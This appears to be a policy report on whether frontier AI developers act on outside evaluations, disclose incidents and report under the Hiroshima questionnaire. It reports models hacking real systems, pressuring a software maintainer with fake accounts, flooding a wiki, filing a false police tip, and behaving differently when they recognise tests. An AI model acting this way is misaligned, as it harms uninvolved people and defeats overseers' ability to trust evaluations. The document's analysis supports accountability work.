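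Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get little time, limited information and limited access to the model. METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and worked with earlier versions of the model. If a developer changes a model after outsiders have tested it, the test results may not hold for the released version. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

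When evaluators test the finished product, they learn what an ordinary user could get the model to do. A weak result may only mean that the safeguards worked during the test. Evaluators can learn what the model could do for someone who stole it or got round its defences by testing a version with its safeguards reduced or removed.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside testing has used external interfaces, through which evaluators send requests to a model and read its answers. Such testing reveals little about how a company uses the model internally. It may also become less reliable, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to be able to examine and alter a model's internal computations, because the model's written reasoning may not mention that it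 has recognised a test.

Embedded assessments, a newer arrangement, give evaluators roughly the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee has. METR carried out the first one in March 2026. Outside evaluators have since investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The conditions for publishing outside tests vary. METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, a condition METR said did not apply to its other reports. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels each of METR's evaluations as a partnership or as done without company involvement. Most of the recent ones are partnerships, but the June 2025 tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models were not. Readers can see from the labels whether a developer cooperated, but not on what terms.

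Researchers who test models without a developer's invitation may risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered them comprehensive protection and that company policies often discouraged their work. The bounty programmes that developers promised the White House did not fill this gap. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that in 2024 Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, from their programmes.

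### Government testing since Bletchley

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the same month as the Bletchley agreement on government testing. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. But in April 2024 Politico reported that, of the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-release access to its models.

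The US institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The US and UK institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their results within weeks of each launch. The Trump administration later renamed the US body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated both agreements to reflect its priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported.

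Those three companies signed in May 2026. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that by then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The number of evaluations is hard to interpret because NIST did not say how many took place before release, and testers may have evaluated one model several times.

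Government testing is one of the practices the pledges are more likely to have affected. Neither institute existed before November 2023, and the leading American developers now give at least one government early access. However, the US government gets its access through separate agreements with each company, and companies have their own reasons to want the testing. For example, a government can test for nuclear or biological dangers using classified knowledge that a company may not have.

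Arrangements for outside testing became less open and less international during 2026. In November, the US administration declined to release key documents about its unpublished testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In September, Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first (Stan, 2026,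 *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad.

Anthropic did not breach the Seoul commitments by withholding the model, because the commitments mention sharing information with a company's home government but give other countries no right to test. The Bletchley understanding did not entitle the UK to access any particular model either. A developer can therefore keep all its promises on testing even if a government that has tested its models for years loses access.

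The public can no longer tell whether the US centre, renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is testing as many models as before. It has stopped publishing its research, has no permanent leader and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an account that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that politics could bias the centre's findings, while others expect it to gain influence and perhaps money.

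### What became of 1,120 findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examines whether developers act on what outsiders find. Harvard's Belfer Center published it in November 2026. The four researchers collected evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, split them into separate findings and narrowed these down in stages.

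| Stage | What counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Evaluations published between March 2023 and August 2026 | 449 |
| Findings | Each distinct finding about frontier models in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | Test results about an identifiable model or developer that may reveal a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Significant risks | Adverse findings that met risk criteria fixed in advance | 179 |
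| No documented response | Significant risks for which the company documented no specific and proportionate response | 154 |

To count as a response, a company's action had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 significant findings received such a response. The other 154 did not, which gives the study's headline figure of 86%.

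Governments responded similarly. Casper and his colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

During cybersecurity tests at AISI in July 2026, models acted against real people who were not involved in the evaluation. In the worst instance, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted but called the incident serious.

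The finding concerns a named model, and developers' safety frameworks commonly cover both cyberattacks and loss of control, so it would count as adverse. It would probably count as a significant risk too. Anthropic then published its own analysis of why the model had behaved this way. An analysis is not a mitigation, so by itself it would leave the finding among those without a response. If Anthropic also added a safeguard and publicly credited the institute's finding, the case would count as a documented response. If it retrained the model and said nothing, the case would not count, even though the danger might be gone. (The study's own coders might have left this case out altogether, because it was an accident during a test and not a planned result.)

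### How to read the 86%

For about six in seven of the most serious published findings, an outsider cannot confirm from the company's own statements that it fixed the problem because of the finding. Companies may have made such fixes without disclosing them, but the lack of disclosure is still a weakness in a system that depends on public trust.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings with no documented response. A developer may fix a flaw quietly so as not to alert attackers, announce a new safeguard without saying who prompted it, or replace the model before anyone asks about the old one. Developers also had only about three months to respond to the newest findings before the study appeared.

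The sample could skew the figure in either direction. It includes only published reports, so it misses problems that testers raised privately and the developer fixed before launch. Most of CAISI's work may fall into this group. Evaluators who need a company's approval to publish may also soften or omit their harshest findings, and companies might have been slow to act on those too.

The 86% also doesn't measure broken promises, because none of the main pledges requires a company to answer each outside finding in public and credit the finder. Under the Seoul commitments, companies should consider outside evaluators' results as appropriate, which they can do without telling anyone, so a company with no documented responses might not have breached anything.

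The study provides even less evidence about the effect of the pledges. It covers only four months before the White House commitments, too short a period for a baseline, and the overall figure does not separate signatories from other developers. Developers may have responded even less often before 2023, or the share may not have changed. The figure would be more useful if researchers repeated the count every year with the same definitions.

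### Responses on the public record

Some responses are well documented. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic said that testing by the US and UK institutes had led it to restructure part of its safeguards instead of patching a single weakness. Both companies named the testers and described what changed, which is what the Belfer Center study looked for.

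In both cases, the testers worked closely with the developer and found a specific fault that engineers could fix. Other findings have no obvious fix. For example, a developer may not know how to stop a model from behaving better when it recognises a test. This could explain part of the 86% even if developers were willing to act, although a company could still restrict access to the model while it looked for a fix.

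Developers have also responded by promising more outside scrutiny. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic began to expand their work with evaluators after the incidents of summer 2026. It also reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Because these promises followed accidents that the companies could hardly ignore, they are weak evidence that routine findings change what developers do.

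### The case for formal audits

METR's Chris Painter told Transformer in 2024 that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth". Brundage and colleagues describe what such assessments might involve. Auditors would see confidential information, check a company's claims against its practice, and examine the whole organisation, including its security and its internal use of models. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies cannot replace this by publishing more, because many relevant details are rightly confidential and need an expert to interpret them.

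They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

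Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An audit's conclusions would expire once the model or its safeguards changed enough to undermine them.

Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out such audits, so they may gain from the proposal. Casper also contributed to the paper, and his Belfer Center study likewise recommends formal procedures for access, response and follow-up. The two recommendations are therefore not fully independent.

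Another objection is that auditors would have too little to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports a role for outside evaluators but worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model might also do well on alignment tests only because training taught it to game them. An auditor could then certify that a company had followed its policy without knowing whether the policy made the model safe.

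This objection is strong for loss of control but weaker elsewhere. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it described, whether outsiders saw the version it released, and whether it fixed a flaw it claimed to have fixed. The last check would address much of the uncertainty in the Belfer figure, because an auditor could confirm a private repair without publishing the details. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also examines how to make the results useful now that leading companies have committed to letting evaluators see their operations.

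### Why developers limit access

Developers publicly support outside testing, within limits. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says outside testing helps validate safety claims and guard against blind spots. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes it as a complement to internal teams' work, for use "where appropriate". This wording leaves the developer to decide when outside testing is needed, much as the Seoul text does.

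Security is the most convincing reason for caution. Each additional person with deep access adds a way for a model or its secrets to leak. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, examines this tension between access and security in detail. Sharing a version without safeguards is especially dangerous. AISI's July incident shows that even a well-funded government tester can fail to contain a model, and the institute has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring.

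Developers have a commercial reason to limit testing time, since another month of testing delays a release while rivals launch theirs. Early results may also become outdated if the model is still changing. Developers can also reasonably question the quality of some tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which may miss what an agent can do with tools over several hours. But developers' restrictions may contribute to this problem, because evaluators with little time and information are less able to build better tests.

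Confidentiality is the main obstacle to letting outside evaluators examine a model's internal workings. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, developers will not grant this access because it could expose trade secrets. The paper proposes running the model on protected hardware, where evaluators could analyse its internal signals without seeing its parameters, and filtering what leaves the system. If this works, developers would have less reason to refuse deep access on grounds of secrecy, but evaluators would not get more time before a release, and developers would not be obliged to act on the findings.

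## Incident reports by developers

Outside evaluators usually test a model for a few weeks, whereas its developer can monitor it throughout training, internal use and commercial use. When something goes wrong, the developer is often the only one with records of what happened. The term "incident reporting" is used for four quite different practices, and the pledges cover some more fully than others.

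| Practice | Who publishes | Since when | What the pledges asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-mortems on a company's own failures | The developer | Before the pledges | Hiroshima code: "work towards" reporting incidents |
| Reports on misuse by users | The developer | 2024 (OpenAI), 2025 (Anthropic) | Sharing information on attempts to get round safeguards, but not publishing it |
| Confidential sharing with governments or rivals | Nobody | Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts: "work toward" sharing information |
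| Databases built mainly from news reports | Non-profits and the OECD | 2020 | Nothing |

The Hiroshima code comes closest to promising public incident reports, because civil society and academia are among the intended recipients. But a developer could tell a single university about an incident and claim to have complied.

### From known failures to unknown ones

Developers published incident reports before they had signed any voluntary AI commitments. In March 2023, OpenAI took four days to explain a bug that had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats and exposed some subscribers' payment details. In spring 2025, it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users, and published two explanations within about a week. The reports on both incidents were prompt and fairly detailed, but OpenAI could not have kept the problems quiet because users had already noticed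 them.

The 2026 reports are better evidence of a company's willingness to disclose, because they mostly concern events that few outsiders could have seen. Many of these events happened during tests, but they count as incidents because the models affected real people or systems outside the test.

The disclosures began in July, when OpenAI reported the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and announced on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The order of events suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, and there is no sign that a pledge did.

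That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an outside review, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

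The table shows how long the public waited to hear about some of the incidents disclosed that summer and autumn.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: fourth case of unauthorised access | January 2026 | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Google: access to three companies' systems | May 2026 | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |
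| Anthropic: actions during AISI's tests | July 2026 | 4 August | AISI |
| Anthropic: false tip to police | 18 July 2026 | 9 October | Anthropic and the police |
| OpenAI: posts on a German wiki | At least several weeks before disclosure | 4 September | Independent researchers |
| OpenAI: six further incidents | From October 2025 | 16 September | OpenAI |

The government institute was by far the fastest to report. Anthropic's detailed account of the AISI case, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), came eleven weeks after the institute's report.

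### Cases that outsiders revealed

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had filled a long-dormant German software wiki with roughly 17,000 posts. The researchers had reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

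Twelve days after the researchers' report, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on incidents that the public had not heard about. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure:

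- Any employee may flag a suspected case, and can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against disclosure.
- OpenAI publishes a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days.
- It allows twelve business days if the case needs a minor investigation.
- Complex cases, such as those that involve third parties, take longer and have no fixed limit.

This is more precise than anything in the international pledges. But OpenAI still decides which track each case belongs on, and incidents that harm people outside the company are most likely to end up on the slowest one.

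Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that there was "currently no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards". The G7's Hiroshima code, published nearly three years earlier, includes an action on incidents, but developers evidently still had no shared understanding of what to report or when.

Whether a developer discloses an incident can depend on how it defines misalignment. In May, Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test conducted by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. Google did not tell the public until the Wall Street Journal approached it, and said it had not considered the episode an example of misalignment because the model stopped once it recognised its mistake, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026). On that definition, Google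 could have adopted OpenAI's framework in full and still not disclosed the episode.

Anthropic makes a useful comparison. It had signed the same White House and Seoul commitments as Google, and faults in Irregular's testing had led to similar incidents with its models. Irregular told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that it had notified the relevant companies in late July. Anthropic went public on 30 July and Google seven weeks later. With the pledges and the evaluator the same, the difference in timing must have come from something else, such as each company's own policy or its view of how serious the events were. (Google did contact the affected companies, so it was silent only towards the public.)

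### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It described the report as part of an effort to publish more often than its system cards and periodic risk reports allow. The report groups the incidents into four categories, including the submission of sensitive forms on real websites. In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a police website during an automated test.

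| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The police website receives the tip | – |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 9 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 2 |

The first three dates come from the police statement, as reported in 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic's report says the company shared the finding on 8 October, once its technical review was complete. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the police met that day. The meeting may explain the discrepancy.

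The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. Detection took 72 of the 81 days before the police heard about it. A strict publication deadline could have removed only part of the other nine days, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. If OpenAI's twelve-day limit starts when somebody flags a case, Anthropic would have met it with three business days to spare. Neither OpenAI's framework nor any of the main pledges sets a deadline for developers to detect an incident.

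Anthropic described this case in some detail, including the model's name, the relevant instructions and most of the tip's wording. It did not name the organisations involved in any of the incidents, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public knows which police department received the tip because the department identified itself. Its staff also found the tip in the website's records and confirmed that it had been marked as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). This gave outsiders an independent check on part of Anthropic's account, which they lack for the cases involving unnamed agencies.

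Anthropic judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than those it had reported in July and September. That may well be right, but the company was assessing its own incidents. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight group, welcomed the voluntary disclosure and said it underlined the need for credible third-party verification.

Anthropic made the report public, although no pledge required it to. It had signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities the day after it discovered the tip, but that accord only asks companies to report to their boards. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

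Scheduled reports can reveal failures that journalists and affected outsiders would not find. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Around 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same fault had switched off logging, which would make it harder to establish whether anyone had exploited the missing filters.

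These risk reports show how Anthropic applies its safety framework, so they are more closely linked to the Seoul commitments than its other disclosures. But Anthropic had its framework before the commitments, and new laws also require developers to report some incidents to the authorities.

### Reports on misuse

Misuse reports describe what users did with a model, usually after the company has closed their accounts. OpenAI published an early one with Microsoft in February 2024. The two companies identified five state-backed hacking groups that used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. Two of the groups were linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI closed the accounts and concluded that its models gave the groups only limited help beyond what other tools already offered.

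Later reports are more systematic. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and labels each group so that readers can follow it across cases. It also attempts to estimate how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Such estimates are useful because a criminal who used a chatbot might have done the same harm without it.

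Developers have published on misuse more regularly than on their models' own failures, probably because a misuse report shows a company catching wrongdoers, while a post-mortem exposes its mistakes. Developers also choose which cases to describe, and readers of a report on ten operations can't tell whether the company caught nearly everyone or missed hundreds.

OpenAI published its first report less than four months after the release of the Hiroshima code, which covers misuse after deployment. The timing is consistent with the code having prompted the report. However, security companies, including OpenAI's partner Microsoft, had published similar reports on state-backed hackers for years, and ChatGPT had recently given these groups a new tool to report on, so OpenAI may simply have adopted Microsoft's practice.

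### What companies tell one another

Leading developers set up the Frontier Model Forum in line with the White House pledge. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

Outsiders can confirm that the agreement exists but cannot tell whether companies use it. The Forum does not regularly publish how many warnings members exchange, how quickly they pass them on, or what recipients do about them. Some of this secrecy keeps attackers from learning about unfixed flaws, but publishing a yearly total would carry much less risk than publishing the details.

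The incidents involving Irregular would have been a good test of the arrangement, because several members were exposed to the same faults and an early warning from one might have spared the others. According to the public record, Irregular notified the companies in late July, but it is unclear whether any member had already warned the rest through the Forum.

Confidential reports to governments are equally hard to assess. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House on the cases in its October report, but readers know about the briefing only because the company mentioned it.

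### Why a rising count is ambiguous

Independent databases record AI incidents without relying on developers to publish their own failures. The best known, the AI Incident Database, opened to the public in 2020. Its editors compile incidents largely from news coverage. The OECD has also run a monitor since 2023 that gathers news reports automatically. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, which takes its figures from the AI Incident Database, lists 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023.

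The increase could mean that AI systems became more harmful, that people used them more, or that journalists and volunteers recorded a larger share of what went wrong. The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

In this invented example, the recorded total doubles although AI has become safer to use.

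| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to AI systems | 10 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 100 | 50 |
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share recorded | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 |

The real increase, from 149 recorded incidents to 233, could also have come from better recording alone. If the true number of incidents had stayed the same, a rise in the share recorded from 10% to 15.6% would have been enough. Anthropic's count of known cases of unauthorised access, for example, rose from three to four because the company looked at more transcripts, and the fourth case was already months old.

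The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of whether pledges work, because a pledge that made companies more candid would raise the number. Careless readers would mistake the increase for a decline in safety.

News-based databases also miss events that nobody reports. The Philadelphia tip sat unnoticed among the website's spam, so it could hardly have entered a database before Anthropic disclosed it. Counts also depend on how editors divide events into incidents. An editor could record Anthropic's October report as one incident, as four or as one for each affected organisation. Editors can add old incidents later, so the total for a past year may keep growing.

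### No usable series around Hiroshima or Seoul

Researchers would need a record of developers' disclosures that began well before the Hiroshima code of October 2023 or the Seoul commitments of May 2024, and that kept the same definitions, to detect a change after either one. The AI Incident Database goes back far enough, but it mainly reflects press coverage. OpenAI's misuse reports began after the Hiroshima code and cover only the cases the company selects. Companies' post-mortems are too irregular to form a series, and the Frontier Model Forum's exchanges are private.

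Researchers could build a partial record from old blog posts by noting when each incident happened, when the developer found it and when the public learned of it. The record would omit incidents that developers never disclosed, and a pledge on reporting should have reduced the number of those. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts is closer to what researchers need, because it gives the number of records searched as well as the number of incidents found. If developers repeated such scans every year with the same method, researchers could see whether incidents had become rarer, but the first scan came more than two years after the Seoul summit.

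## Company self-reports, surveys and interviews

Published documents rarely show whether a company added a test because of a pledge or would have run it anyway. Its employees may know, so researchers have tried asking them. The largest collection of companies' own accounts comes from the OECD's questionnaire on the Hiroshima code.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 governments asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies apply the code. A task force of 17 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral AI, helped to design one. The original version, launched in February 2025, turns the code's 11 actions into 39 questions in seven parts:

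1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and securing information
3. public reporting on advanced AI systems
4. company governance and incident management
5. labelling AI-generated content
6. research on safety and social risks
7. benefits to people and the wider world

Companies can choose how much to write, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The form takes about three to four hours to complete, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

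OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. Under the OECD's rules, they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Companies attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD can drop a company from its page of participants for giving false information or acting against its own report, but somebody other than the staff would have to discover the problem.

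### Who reported and who did not

Thirteen companies promised in February 2025 to take part in the first round of reporting, which closed on 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Twelve of them had reports online by 23 April, and Amazon's appeared on 31 October.

Companies have been slower to keep a similar promise from May 2026, when more than 50 organisations, named by the OECD (2026), pledged to complete a new version of the form. On 30 November, the OECD's list of submissions included 2026 reports from fewer than four in ten of them. Amazon, Mistral and SoftBank were among those without one, though they can still file. About a third of the 31 reports that the OECD published in October came from organisations that were not on its list of pledgers, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT.

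The table shows which of the better-known model developers have taken part.

| Company | Helped design the questionnaire | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026, by 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | October | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | April | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | April | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | April | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | No |
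| OpenAI | Yes | April | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | No |

Meta and Mistral helped to write the form, so they are very unlikely to have overlooked it. Two Seoul signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, could not submit it in the first round because organisations from the United Arab Emirates were ineligible.

Participants are supposed to report every year. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 had filed again by the end of November 2026.

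### What companies said about testing

In *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025), the OECD analysed the first 20 reports. Many organisations said they used red-teaming and other adversarial tests, often with AI tools, and combined numerical measures with expert judgement. Developers of highly capable models said they had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms concentrated on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods, according to the summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Smaller organisations paid more attention to risks in their own sector. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier analysis of 19 reports, noted that some participants also relied on outside auditors or expert panels to check their risk management.

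These findings describe what companies say they do and give little sign that the code prompted these practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, had published capability thresholds well before the questionnaire existed. Hersey (2025) reports in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that many participants also cited European legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

In January 2026, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research organisations, published a less favourable assessment, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed designers of the questionnaire, companies and civil society groups.

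The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. This can make it hard to compare how thoroughly two companies test, because one report may describe a general policy and the other how the company handled a single model.

Most answers were high-level and hard to verify. Companies described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures, such as error rates or benchmark results, that would show how well these worked. Most also did not clearly distinguish their current practices from those they were piloting or planning. A hypothetical company could write "our approach includes expert red-teaming for biological risks" whether thirty biologists had tested its last model or it only planned to hire some next year.

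The questions were part of the problem, because many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company could answer without explaining how it did X. But Bogen and colleagues also found that some leading model developers relied heavily on links to their own system cards and policies, even though they had the staff to answer fully. They suggest that intense public scrutiny may lead companies to give less detail. Links also make it harder to follow a company over time, because it can edit the linked page after filing its report.

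The survey is better evidence about the questionnaire's audience than about developers' conduct. Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group. Even among these interested respondents, about half had heard of the questionnaire but did not know it in detail. A company risks little damage to its reputation by submitting a vague report that few people will read.

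Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the study's contributors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it was published. These ties might have made the team more lenient toward the companies, so they are no reason to discount the study's criticisms.

### Version 2.0 and the first results of 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026. The new form distinguishes between organisations that develop models, build applications or only deploy them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. It also covers AI agents. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions now combine tick boxes with space for a description, which lets readers count how many organisations report a practice.

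Tick-box answers should make reports easier to compare, but ticking a box takes even less effort than writing a vague paragraph, and the OECD still does not verify the answers.

The OECD has extended the deadline for reports to be included in its next full analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027. Its *Governing agentic AI* gives early results on agents from the 31 reports filed between June and September. Twenty-six of the organisations build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 report specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach. This wider assessment matters because the harm in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic came from what the models could reach.

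These figures are shares of all participants, not of frontier developers alone. The OECD (2026) designed the new version to attract small and medium-sized firms, and it succeeded. The 31 participants include a Korean preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro, each of which counts as much as OpenAI in the totals. A change in the percentages between 2025 and 2026 could therefore come entirely from the change in who replied.

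An annual report can also go out of date quickly. The OECD lists Anthropic's and Google's latest reports under the second quarter of 2026. The public did not learn until July and September that both companies' models had entered outside systems during tests.

### What participants say changed

Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, came closer to asking what the reporting exercise had changed. In April and May 2025 they interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 participating organizations, usually the employees who had drafted the answers. Seven of the companies were Japanese, and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The interviews lasted about 30 to 45 minutes per company. The researchers promised anonymity and asked people to speak for themselves, not for their employers.

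The interviewees had different reasons for taking part. Some wanted to show international bodies that their company followed emerging norms, and others hoped to influence national regulators. Companies that sell to other businesses saw the report as something to show clients who ask about risk. Others were writing for consumers, shareholders or prospective employees. None of these aims requires a company to test its models differently, although a client who reads the report might demand better tests.

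Many interviewees also described benefits inside the company. To answer the questions, they had to bring together departments that did not normally share information, and this helped staff agree on who was responsible for what. Participants similarly told the OECD that the work had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams.

Some companies answered the questionnaire mostly by rearranging information they had already published, while others had to gather information internally and write new documents. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments involved and to coordinate their answers. Any effect was probably larger in companies that had to gather new information, because the others had done most of the work before they received the questionnaire.

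This is some of the most direct evidence that a voluntary commitment changed anything inside a company. It is plausible, partly because the reported benefits are modest and the same people criticised the form, calling it long and repetitive and saying that the purpose of some questions was unclear. People who only wanted to flatter the organisers would probably have said less about its faults.

Ema and colleagues describe better coordination, but they give no example of a company that added a safety test, delayed a release or published a result it would otherwise have withheld. The benefits also came from filling in the questionnaire rather than from following the code. A company could learn a lot about its own departments by describing practices that the code had not changed.

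The choice of interviewees probably makes the findings more favourable. All of them came from companies that had chosen to report, so nobody from Meta or xAI was interviewed about why their company had not. Eight of the 19 participants, including Anthropic, were not interviewed either, in some cases because they did not reply. Some sessions included several companies, which may have made people less willing to admit weaknesses in front of a competitor. The paper's sample questions cover the form's benefits, its faults and the incentives to take part, but not what the company would have done without the code.

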